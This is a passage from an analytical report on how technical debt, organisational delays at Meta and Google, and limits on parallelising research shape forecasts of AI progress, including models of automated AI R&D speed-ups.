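Both accounts come from companies that sell coding agents, and a company has little reason to publicise a rewrite that failed. The reported sizes and dates are easier to trust than the estimates of how long people would have taken. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a summary of a post by OpenAI, includes a similar estimate for a new product. Three to seven engineers directed agents that wrote about a million lines of code in five months, which OpenAI estimates was roughly a tenth of the usual time. That team started with an empty repository, so it had no existing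 technical debt to work around.

Rewrites suit agents because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex notes that agents are most likely to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. One of the new faults in Bun's rewrite from Zig to Rust came from a line that looked the same in both languages. Zig always ran the line, but Rust left it out of the release build, so the fault did not appear in the build that developers use for testing.

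*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it "dangerously naive" to expect a few engineers with AI to modernise a multi-million-line system in months. The essay responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one million lines of code per engineer per month. Sumner's port went faster than that, so the speed of writing code is no longer a good objection. But the essay is about old systems in government and finance, many of which presumably lack anything like Bun's tests.

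Teams translating old code can sometimes use a looser check than whether the new code reproduces everything the old code did. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, used an AI model to translate a coding agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and used public benchmarks to guide the corrections. A benchmark shows whether the new agent completes certain tasks.

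### Whether AI repays debt faster than it creates it

Faster coding does not by itself make technical debt more worth repairing, because it reduces both the work of repair and the extra work the debt causes. Whether repair becomes more worthwhile depends on which falls further, as the earlier data loader example shows.

| Case | Repair | Extra time per new source | Sources before repair pays |
|---|---|---|---|
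| Without AI | 10 days | 1 day | 10 |
| AI makes both five times faster | 2 days | 0.2 days | 10 |
| AI makes repair ten times faster and conversion twice as fast | 1 day | 0.5 days | 2 |

In the second case, the team still needs ten new sources to justify the repair, although it may reach ten sooner if AI also helps it add sources more often. In the third case, two sources are enough. The 2026 rewrites resemble the third case, because very large repairs became practical while everyday work on the old code remained as frustrating as before.

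A faithful port removes only some of the debt, however. Sumner kept Bun's existing design so that his team would still understand the code, and left design improvements for later. At GitHub, the team now owns a large amount of code that no person has read in full. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* describes Margaret-Anne Storey's argument that generative AI moves debt around rather than removing it. A team may have cleaner code but a poorer shared understanding of how it works and why. That matters less if agents can reliably explain and repair the code.

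For AI companies, technical debt is probably easiest to fix in glue code and other ordinary software. Engineers can check a rewritten data loader by confirming that it delivers the same text in the same order as the old one. A fix to an entangled data mixture or a feedback loop is meant to change the model's behaviour, so the team has to train models to find out whether it helped. AI agents can propose many more fixes of this kind, but testing each one uses chips that could otherwise run experiments that might improve the next model.

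On current evidence, AI has made technical debt much cheaper to fix where good tests exist and the company decides to spend the money. In everyday use, however, the tools of 2024 and 2025 added debt, mostly by adding code. Nobody has published comparable measurements for the agents of late 2026 or for a frontier company's training pipeline, so forecasters have no firm basis for assuming that the share of time these companies lose to debt is now rising or falling.

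## Late models: when trouble at one company slows the whole field

Outsiders mostly notice organisational friction when a company misses a release date. Meta and Google each missed several in 2025 and 2026, and many observers dismissed one or the other as a serious competitor. But a late model at one company slows the field only if nobody else releases something as good in the meantime, so the field's delay can be much shorter than the company's.

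### How late large technology projects run

AI companies rarely publish their schedules, so the best statistics on delays come from other technology projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, compared plans with results for 1,471 IT projects, such as customer management systems. Public agencies ran 92 per cent of them, and 83 per cent were in the United States. On average the projects exceeded their budgets by 27 per cent. One in six went badly wrong, exceeding their budgets by an average of 200 per cent and their schedules by almost 70 per cent.

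Delays were common even in projects that controlled their costs. *Double Whammy* (2013) reports similar cost figures and an average schedule overrun of 55 per cent in the better-performing three quarters of projects. In *Overspend?* (2013), a typical public-sector project met its budget but took 24 per cent longer than its managers expected, and the worst 18 per cent of projects overran their schedules by 41 per cent. If a company expects to finish a model in a year, an overrun of 24 to 70 per cent would delay it by three to eight months.

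*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects. The median project cost what its managers had estimated, but the average ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8 because a few projects went far over budget. One small software job had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. Delays also had a long tail among the 962 projects with schedule data. The fitted curve implies that a project more than 8 per cent late has a (x/1.08)^−2.3 chance of taking more than x times its planned duration. That is 24 per cent for twice the planned duration and 5 per cent for four times.

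Overruns can have a long tail when the parts of a project depend on one another. Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated a system of 300 components, let one of them overrun at random, and passed the overrun on to every component linked to it. About half the components had no links, but one was linked to 75 others, so the same initial overrun could stay where it was or spread through much of the system. The simulated overruns had a long tail like the real ones, although the researchers had built in the highly connected components. A frontier model is probably at least as interdependent, because of entanglement.

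Sometimes the first problem comes from how a company organises its people. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe how Airbus's German and Spanish sites used an older version of the design software for the A380 airliner than its British and French sites did. The configurations did not match, and Airbus announced two successive six-month delays.

The true record is probably worse than these figures, because only 29 of the 367 companies that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached shared their data, and the sample leaves out cancelled projects. But an overrun depends on how optimistic the plan was as well as how slowly people worked. A company that promises a model in June and delivers it in September may have worked faster than a rival that promises one in December and delivers it on time.

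### Meta: from Llama 4 to Muse

In spring 2024 Meta released Llama 3, a family of language models that developers and independent reviewers praised. Two unnamed people told The Information that Meta delayed the next version, Llama 4, at least twice, partly because it did worse than the company had hoped on reasoning and mathematics tests.

Meta released the smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025 but held back the largest, Behemoth. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model's release slipped to June and then to "fall or later" because engineers struggled to improve it enough. Senior executives reportedly blamed the team that had built Llama 4. Meta did not comment and had never publicly committed to a date, so outsiders cannot say exactly how late Behemoth was.

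The Journal also reported that 11 of the 14 researchers who wrote the original Llama paper in 2023 had left Meta, and that a different team had built the later versions. Meta may have lost knowledge it needed for Llama 4 when those researchers left. But if the newer team also built Llama 3, it had already succeeded once without most of the original group.

In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old start-up founder, in charge of a reorganised AI effort. Meta also began making rivals' researchers the very large offers that Altman complained about. Lambert (2026) writes in *RSI's human factors* that the old Llama organisation was known for political infighting and that Meta was right to break it up.

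The new lab replaced Llama with a family of models named Muse. A year after Wang's appointment, Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) described the first of them, Muse Spark, as Meta's most credible model yet, and also mentioned early research problems and internal politics. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that by mid-November 2026 a later model, Muse Wonder, was third on Arena, a site where users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. Meta recovered, but it took about a year to produce a credible model and longer to get near the top.

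The reorganisation did not fix everything. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, argue that the new lab has much of what it needs to catch up, but that layers of middle managers in the teams that supply its computers hold it back. For example, Meta bought an unusual version of Nvidia's GB200 servers, with one AI chip for each general-purpose processor instead of the standard two. The design suited the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and Zuckerberg had insisted that servers work for the whole business. Ma and colleagues estimate that these servers cost 14 per cent more to own and run than the standard ones, and that the language-model teams made no use of the extra parts. At that price, a fixed budget buys about 12 per cent less computing. What looks from outside like a shortage of chips can therefore start as a compromise between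 departments. (The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips, and the article does not give Meta's side.)

### Google DeepMind: from Gemini 3.5 Pro to Gemini 4

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, arguably the best model in the world at the time, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it. In April 2026 Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of staff to move faster, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026).

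In May Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the next major model would arrive in June. Observers expected it to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never came out (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). The model missed dates in June and mid-July (肖圆, 2026, *谷歌AI人事动荡*), and by August it had missed three deadlines (Nolan, 2026, *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*). Meanwhile, Google released smaller, cheaper models under the name Flash. Bloomberg reported that the company was holding back its flagship to improve it, particularly at coding (cited in Reuters, 2026, *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals*).

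Several of Google's best-known researchers left during these months. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic. On 5 August Demis Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind and became its chairman. His deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over and reports directly to Pichai. On the same day Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other leading researchers to found a company called Discovery Loop. Google's parent company invested in Discovery Loop, and Google Cloud supplies its computing.

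Staff and management disagree about why this happened. Six current and former DeepMind employees told Axios that low morale had contributed to the delay, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026). Some blamed an agreement in April that let the US military use Google's technology, and others were tired of always being a step behind. Google denied that morale was holding back its models. It said it had lost a smaller share of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90 per cent of the people it offered AI jobs accepted. Both accounts could be true, since losing Dean affects the turnover rate no more than losing a new graduate. Engineers also told Nolan that power was moving from DeepMind's London office to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed that too and said DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research.

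On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index that combines several tests, and was Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months. Bloomberg reported that some employees who had tried it found its performance lacking, a claim Google called inaccurate. Four weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

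### What caused the delays

The best-supported explanation for Google's delay is that it neglected coding. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan this, and sources told Reuters that internal tests had shown Gemini behind its rivals at coding. An employee who had worked on training told Axios that Google had not made coding agents a priority while it defended its search business against ChatGPT. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether the same few people spoke to several outlets. But the models' test results are consistent with the explanation. Carbon came second on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, a result the testers singled out because Google had historically done badly in that area.

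A wrong technical priority can be partly a result of organisational friction. Google had a search business to protect, which gave it more reason to neglect coding than a company that sold only AI models would have had. Meta's executives blamed the team, but part of the difficulty was probably technical. Nusca notes that OpenAI and others were also struggling to improve their largest models at the time.

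A lack of compute explains less of these delays. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) argues that Google left DeepMind short of compute by selling its AI chips, known as TPUs, to competitors, and estimates that Anthropic is buying more than a fifth of all the TPUs Google ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. Most of those deliveries were still to come when Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its dates, though Google was already renting chips to Anthropic. Google reached first place less than three months after the article appeared, which is too soon to have built new data centres. It could have moved existing chips to DeepMind in that time, so poor allocation remains a possible cause, but allocation is a management decision rather than a physical limit. Meta also had money for chips, since it planned to spend about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025.

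The timing makes the effect of the departures hard to judge. Argon appeared eight weeks after Dean left, and a frontier model takes months to train, so the people who left had probably done much of the work on it. For the same reason, the new leadership deserves only part of the credit for Gemini 4. Its release shows that Google could finish a model without the people who left, but not whether it can start the next one equally well.

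Google's size may also have slowed its releases. Perfil's *Google retrasa el lanzamiento de Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Spanish, reports that many divisions help prepare each launch, because the model has to work in Search, Maps and YouTube, and that this often causes delays. Yet Google released four models in the seven weeks from 30 September. It initially offered Argon and Carbon only to selected users, which may have let it postpone much of the work of integrating them into its products. If so, the divisions still had to coordinate, but this no longer delayed the first release.

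Some of the delay may have been a sensible choice. Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro and concentrated on Gemini 4. If it moved the staff and chips to Gemini 4, it kept at least some of the research behind the model it dropped.

### The prediction that Google was finished

Two days after the change of leadership, Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's odds of having a state-of-the-art model again had "dropped to zero". They pointed to departures from the teams working on reinforcement learning, the sale of chips to rivals and a bureaucratic, timid culture. They gave almost no weight to the argument that new leaders could make a fresh start. They also thought Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would probably both overtake Google by the end of the year.

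Carbon reached first place on Artificial Analysis' index 82 days later. In mid-November it also led Arena, followed by Argon and Muse Wonder, although its lead over Argon, also a Google model, was within the margin of error. Meta's Muse Wonder beat Carbon on one of Artificial Analysis' tests of office work, so Meta was close. By 18 November Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, which came third on the index behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

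The troubles that Kan and colleagues described were mostly real, but they wrongly treated a bad half-year as permanent. In November 2025 their firm, SemiAnalysis, had described Google's recent months as "win after win". About nine months later it was predicting Google's ruin, and events proved it wrong in less than three months. Lambert, who admits he half-believed that Google was doomed, writes that everyone knew it had the money and talent to build a competitive model but left this out of their forecasts. He also thinks the predictions of doom spurred the Gemini team on, which is plausible but impossible to check.

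Recovery is not guaranteed. Lambert's counterexample is xAI, which lost too many groups of staff without a plan for replacing them. Meta and Google also had other businesses that could pay for a failed year. A start-up with no other income might not have had a second chance after one late model.

### From one company's delay to the field's

Suppose the leading company plans to release a model with a certain ability in January, and the runner-up will reach the same ability g months later. If the leader slips by d months, users get that ability from whichever company releases it first, so the frontier slips by the smaller of d and g. With a two-month gap, a six-month slip delays the field by two months, and a one-month slip delays it by one. If only the runner-up slips, the frontier does not move back.

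By this reasoning, Google's missed deadlines probably barely slowed the field. Kan and colleagues relay industry talk that Gemini 3.5 Pro was roughly as good as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, which would have put it well behind the frontier in summer 2026. Carbon led when Google released it on 28 October, but two rivals had overtaken Google by 18 November. Even if Google had released Carbon six months late, the frontier would have slipped by at most three weeks on that index. This fits the wider record, in which METR's time horizons were growing faster than ever in 2026 while two of the richest companies in the field were behind schedule.

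These comparisons leave out models that companies haven't announced. If a company finishes a model but holds it back, its own researchers can use it in the meantime, so a late release may delay customers more than it delays research. The gap between companies' best internal models could also be wider or narrower than the gap between their public ones.

With more than two companies, each company's arrival date is its planned date plus its delay, and the field's date is the earliest of these. Suppose three companies plan to reach an ability in months 0, 2 and 5, and slip by 6, 4 and 0 months. They arrive in months 6, 6 and 5. The field reaches the ability in month 5 instead of month 0, so it is five months late even though the third company kept to its schedule.

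The effect of competition is clearest when the rivals are equal. Suppose five companies all plan to reach the same capability on the same date, and their delays are independent and exponentially distributed with an average of six months. The chance that any one company is more than t months late is then e^(−t/6). The first to finish is more than t months late only if all five are, which has probability (e^(−t/6))^5 = e^(−5t/6). Its delay is therefore also exponentially distributed, with an average of 6/5 = 1.2 months, compared with six months for each company.

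Very long delays are rarer under an exponential distribution than in the long-tailed IT data. But if delays are independent, long tails harm the field less than they harm a single company. If each of the five companies has a one in four chance of taking more than twice its planned time, all five will do so only about once in a thousand attempts.

### When the whole field slips

The calculation fails if the same cause delays every company. Suppose three months of each company's average delay come from a shared cause and the other three from causes independent of its rivals. The first model then arrives 3 + 3/5 = 3.6 months late on average. Adding more rivals shortens only the independent part, so the field's average delay never falls below three months.

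| Situation | Average delay at each company | Average delay of the first model |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 6 months | 6 months |
| Two equal rivals, independent delays | 6 months | 3 months |
| Five equal rivals, independent delays | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| Five equal rivals, half of the delay shared | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Five equal rivals, all of the delay shared | 6 months | 6 months |

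Shared causes of delay are often physical or legal. A late generation of chips or a slow government review could delay several developers at once. Mills notes that Google put Gemini 4 through the US government's voluntary process for checking models before release. If such checks became compulsory and a backlog built up, every American company would have to wait.

Organisational trouble at one company can also delay rivals that depend on it. Google designs the TPUs that Anthropic buys and rents, and Meta has agreed to rent them too. If departures or internal disputes delayed the next TPU, they could slow all three developers at once. Trouble in the Gemini team has roughly the opposite effect, because departing researchers and the chips Google sells can help its competitors. The gap g then shrinks while d grows, and the field loses even less than the formula suggests.

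A company may feel less need to hurry when its closest competitor stumbles, or may keep a finished model back for longer tests. A competitor's strong release can create urgency, as when OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" after Gemini 3 came out. Nobody seems to have measured how much this competitive pressure matters.

If one company leads the field by a year, a six-month delay there sets the whole field back six months, because no rival gets there sooner. A forecast of the frontier would then depend as much on that company's internal frictions as on its technical skill. In autumn 2026 the top places on public tests changed hands within weeks, so no company was close to having such a lead, at least judging by public models.

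The field's delay also depends on how quickly companies learn from one another. If the five equal rivals each build two generations of a model, and all can start the second as soon as one company finishes the first, the field loses 1.2 months per generation, or 2.4 in all. If each company has to finish its own first model before starting its second, the earliest second-generation model arrives 4.2 months late on average. Over ten generations, the delay is 12 months in the first case and about 40 in the second. A company that is lucky with one model is seldom lucky with ten in a row, so the field loses much less time if the others can build on the leader's work. Job moves, published papers and the study of rivals' products all make that easier.

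Such delays affect the growth rate of AI capabilities only if they also delay the next generation. Suppose companies plan six months for each generation, share what they learn, and double the time horizon twice per generation. With five equal rivals, a generation takes 7.2 months instead of six, so the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If mergers and failures left only two rivals, a generation would take nine months and the horizon would double every 4.5 months, even though no company had become slower. If companies instead started each new model on its planned date regardless of delays to the last one, the same loss of rivals would delay the frontier once, by 1.8 months, and leave its growth rate unchanged.

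## How forecasting models represent the limits on adding researchers

Coordination costs matter most to a forecast when research effort is about to jump. A company that puts thousands of AI agents to work will not speed up in proportion to their number. Most forecasters estimate the speedup with an equation from growth economics, often called the Jones model after the economist Charles Jones.

### The growth equation

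The equation is

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, measured so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. g is the growth rate of A, and R is research effort. Forecasters choose the constant c so that the equation matches the recent pace of progress.

The parallelisation exponent, λ, determines how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by 41 per cent, and doubling the pace takes four times the effort.

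Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from manufacturing. A company can make twice as many cars by building a second, identical factory, but a second laboratory that repeats the work of the first adds almost nothing, because anybody can use the first laboratory's discovery. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results, so duplicated work and the effort of coordinating both push λ below 1. Estimates of λ based on human researchers may also reflect a fall in average ability as a field recruits more people.

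The other exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent if effort stays the same. If λ is also 0.5, effort has to double every time A doubles to keep the growth rate steady.

The table shows what λ implies for a company that suddenly has many more researchers, if researchers are the only input to research or, equivalently, if compute grows along with them.

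| λ | Pace with 50 times the researchers | Researchers needed for ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 times | about 2,150 times as many |
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 100 times as many |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 27 times as many |

This equation has no separate terms for bureaucracy, staff turnover or technical debt. If they always waste the same share of effort, both c and an extrapolated trend already include the loss. If a new friction wastes a fifth of everyone's effort, as though a fifth of the staff had left, progress at λ = 0.5 slows by 11 per cent. The slowdown is less than a fifth because some of the missing work would have duplicated other work. But if slow approvals make every step of the research take 25 per cent longer, progress slows by the full 20 per cent.

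### When AI does the research

Once AI does all the research, better algorithms also increase research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. If R rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes g = c × A^(λ−β). With the number of chips fixed, progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β exceeds 1. Forecasters call this ratio r, the returns to research.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research non-profit Forethought, illustrates the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings require 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each further doubling takes only 1.5 times as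 many papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would prevent this in reality.

The toy example leaves out coordination costs, so λ is 1. Each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, which gives β = 0.58 and r = 1.7. If duplicated work cut λ to 0.5 and β stayed the same, r would fall to 0.85. Progress would then slow down instead of accelerating, with each doubling taking 6 per cent longer than the last.

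Estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. Forethought reports estimates from Epoch AI, which compared growth in the number of researchers with growth in the efficiency of algorithms. For image recognition, the median estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other areas ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem.

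Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the figure of 1.4 and adjusts it five times. It doubles the figure to 2.8 because better algorithms make AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, and raises it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining. It then lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines for discovering new methods, and to 1.2 because improvements should become scarcer. These adjustments are large compared with the difference between 1.2 and 1. Without the doubling for capability, for example, the same steps would end below 1.

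### The values that modellers use

Forethought sets λ at 0.6. It also assumes that labour and compute for experiments each account for half of research effort, so R is the square root of labour times compute. If only the number of researchers rises, progress speeds up in proportion to that number raised to the power of 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). Fifty times as many researchers with the same chips would therefore speed up progress 3.2-fold. Forethought varies the combined exponent from 0.15 to 0.6 and acknowledges that guesswork strongly influences its results.

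Fixed compute also makes acceleration harder, because the relevant ratio becomes λ times labour's share, divided by β. Forethought's median value for β is 0.25, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2. If labour's share were a third, with the other values unchanged, the ratio would be 0.8 and progress would slow.

Forethought treats faster researchers as more valuable than additional ones. It imagines replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold (30^0.3). Making each of them 30 times faster speeds it up a further 5.5-fold (30^0.5), because the extra speed adds no duplicated work and only the limit on compute applies. Together, the two changes give a 15-fold speed-up.

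As a check, Forethought cites a survey in which five AI researchers considered the same scenario. When asked directly, they guessed an average speed-up of fivefold for AI progress as a whole, which Forethought converts to tenfold for software. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the equivalent figure for software was 28-fold. Forethought chose a median of eight, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries. The survey gives some support to the overall speed-up but is little help in estimating λ, since many combinations of λ and labour's share would produce the same speed-up.

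The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* applies the parallelisation penalty only to coding labour. It divides coding into many tasks and adds up what humans and AI agents contribute to each, assuming that extra work on one task makes up only slightly for a shortage on another. It then applies the penalty by raising total coding labour to the power of 0.5. Human engineers and AI agents get the same penalty, although the modellers agree that separate penalties would be better.

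The model next combines coding labour with compute to calculate how many experiments the company can run:

X = (w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In this formula, L is coding labour after the penalty, C is experiment compute after its own penalty (an exponent of 0.65), and w is the weight on compute. The modellers' median for ρ is about −0.155. A negative value means a shortage of one input limits what the other can achieve. For example, if the two inputs had equal weight and a company increased its coding labour 50-fold without buying chips, the penalty would reduce that increase to 7.1-fold. The shortage of compute would then limit the increase in experiments to about 2.5-fold. Even unlimited coding labour would increase the number of experiments only about 90-fold. The modellers are very unsure about this limit. Their 90 per cent interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed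 up research runs from 2 to 201 times.

Finally, the model calculates research effort by multiplying the number of experiments by research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It originally assumed that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. Research effort drives algorithmic progress with an exponent of 1, and only the growing difficulty of finding ideas reduces its effect.

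The simulation uses the same equations in all three of its stages. In the first, AI improves until it becomes an Automated Coder, meaning that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI improves until it matches the best human researchers' taste. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence and eventually the limits of what is possible.

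Coordination costs matter less in the later stages, because research taste is not subject to the parallelisation penalty and a shortage of compute already limits what extra coding labour can add. In 38 per cent of simulations using the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, better taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take less time than the last. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last.

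The AI Futures Project added some serial time to its model in its 2026 update. The simulated company now has to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms, which makes the fastest scenarios rarer. One of the group's forecasters still worried about serial steps that the equations leave out, so in a random quarter of the simulations he set a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

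A shorter model by Thomas Kwa, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has 8 parameters instead of 33. Its growth rate is

g = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(−β)

where L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, C is compute, and α and ζ are constants. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its tasks so quickly that they never hold anything up, so the humans can all work on what remains. When f rises from 50 to 90 per cent, each remaining task gets five times as much human attention. The number of AI agents therefore has no direct effect on the pace.

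The exponent α combines the parallelisation penalty with labour's share of research. Kwa's ranges imply that α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, so the fivefold increase in attention would speed up research by 17 to 76 per cent. METR describes the inputs as educated guesses, based on other models and asking around.

Changing labour's share has little effect on when the model predicts AI will do nearly all AI research, because labour and compute are both growing quickly. Higher values of β, or slower automation for a given gain in capability, delay that date the most. If the model is right, an error in the penalty for adding researchers matters less to forecasts of when automation arrives than to forecasts of how fast AI progresses afterwards.

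| Source | How the limit on adding researchers enters | Pace with 50 times the researchers and the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | λ of 0.6 and a labour share of 0.5 | 3.2 times (1.8 to 10.5) |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Exponent of 0.5 on coding labour, then a limit from compute | About 2.5 times, with equal weights |
| METR's simpler model | α of 0.1 to 0.35 on human labour | 1.5 to 3.9 times |

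Most of these results are well below the 7-fold speed-up that λ = 0.5 gives when researchers are the only input, mainly because compute stays fixed. The modellers read and borrow from one another, so the three results are not independent.

Similar-looking exponents in this literature can mean different things. Kwa (2026) estimates how much AI speeds up researchers at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half their time before AI, and the new code is as useful as the old, their overall speed-up is 8^0.5, or 2.8-fold. The exponent of 0.5 is the share of time spent coding and is unrelated to coordination.

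Kwa then applies a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is roughly labour speed^0.55 × compute^0.45. A 2.8-fold increase in researchers' speed gives a 1.8-fold increase in the pace of research, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold increase in speed. The exponent 0.55 is labour's share and applies to how fast researchers work, so a forecaster estimating the effect of hiring more researchers has to apply λ first.

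### Where the figure of 0.4 comes from

Greenblatt has also used 0.4 for λ, in an online discussion of AI research by large numbers of agents. A reader had suggested that 1,000 AI research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times. Greenblatt replied that even with a harsh exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would be worth about as much as making the existing ones five times faster (50^0.4 = 4.8). He later said that 0.4 was around the harshest penalty he had heard of and that he believed it came from studies of software engineering, though he did not name any.

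Measurements of open-source teams fall both above and below 0.4. The main results of Gote and colleagues imply exponents of 0.66 to 0.80 for a team's total output. Those of Scholtes and colleagues imply 0.14 to 0.25, but only when volunteers who have stopped contributing still count as members. These studies all measure changes to code. Two teams can each write plenty of code and still make the same discovery, so λ for research could be lower than the exponent for software. A value of 0.4 is therefore a reasonable guess, but these studies don't establish it.

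### The SlowCorp argument

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the effect of automation without first choosing a value for λ. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total computing, measured in years of work by Nvidia's H100 chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
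| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of today's frontier companies | Similar to today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier company of the near future. The argument starts from the judgement that SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp, even with the same amount of computing. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of work.

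They then argue that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar change, at least as large, since the company again gets about 50 times as much time, along with more and better staff. They see no reason why such improvements should stop helping at exactly the point the industry has reached. They conclude that AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about twenty times.

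AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast. Anyone who expects such a company to speed up only slightly should therefore expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

The argument depends on the two changes being similar, and Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons they might not be. One is that coordination gets harder as a company grows, so going from 4,000 to 200,000 people may help less than going from 800 to 4,000. They allow for this by giving AutomatedCorp a 50-fold increase in staff and NormalCorp only a fivefold one. The two increases have about the same effect if λ is 0.7 for the smaller one and 0.3 for the larger, since 5^0.7 = 3.1 and 50^0.3 = 3.2.

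A week may also be too short for people to get started on anything, which would make SlowCorp look worse than its resources imply. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving it two weeks instead, and note that 50 uninterrupted years may likewise be worth more than 50 separate ones. They still expect cutting the time to a week to hurt more than extending it to 50 years helps. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp only gains more people as good as NormalCorp's best. If a few exceptional people drive most progress, the loss would matter more than the gain. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that giving AutomatedCorp some superhuman researchers could make the changes match, but they preferred to stay within the human range.

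Companies may also have settled on a mix of labour and compute that suits them, so that any large change leaves one or the other in short supply. Similarly, a farmer would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of the usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes much difference, because the compute used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either input becoming useless.

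One reader of the essay found this reply incomplete. Researchers had years to adapt to the growth in compute, whereas SlowCorp suddenly has 625,000 chips per person while its practices were designed for far fewer. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp that had always had this many chips per person and had, for instance, automated much more of its testing. The reader thought that company would still be slower than NormalCorp but could not guess by how much. This objection is serious because it weakens the tenfold estimate on which the rest of the argument depends.

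Greenblatt and Lifland question the idea that research is already close to the point where better labour stops helping. They imagine aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens could use the same argument to doubt that faster and better researchers would help them much, and they would be wrong if NormalCorp really does outperform SlowCorp. Without evidence about where the limits lie, we have no more reason than the aliens to think we have just reached them. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments on AI research could provide such evidence.

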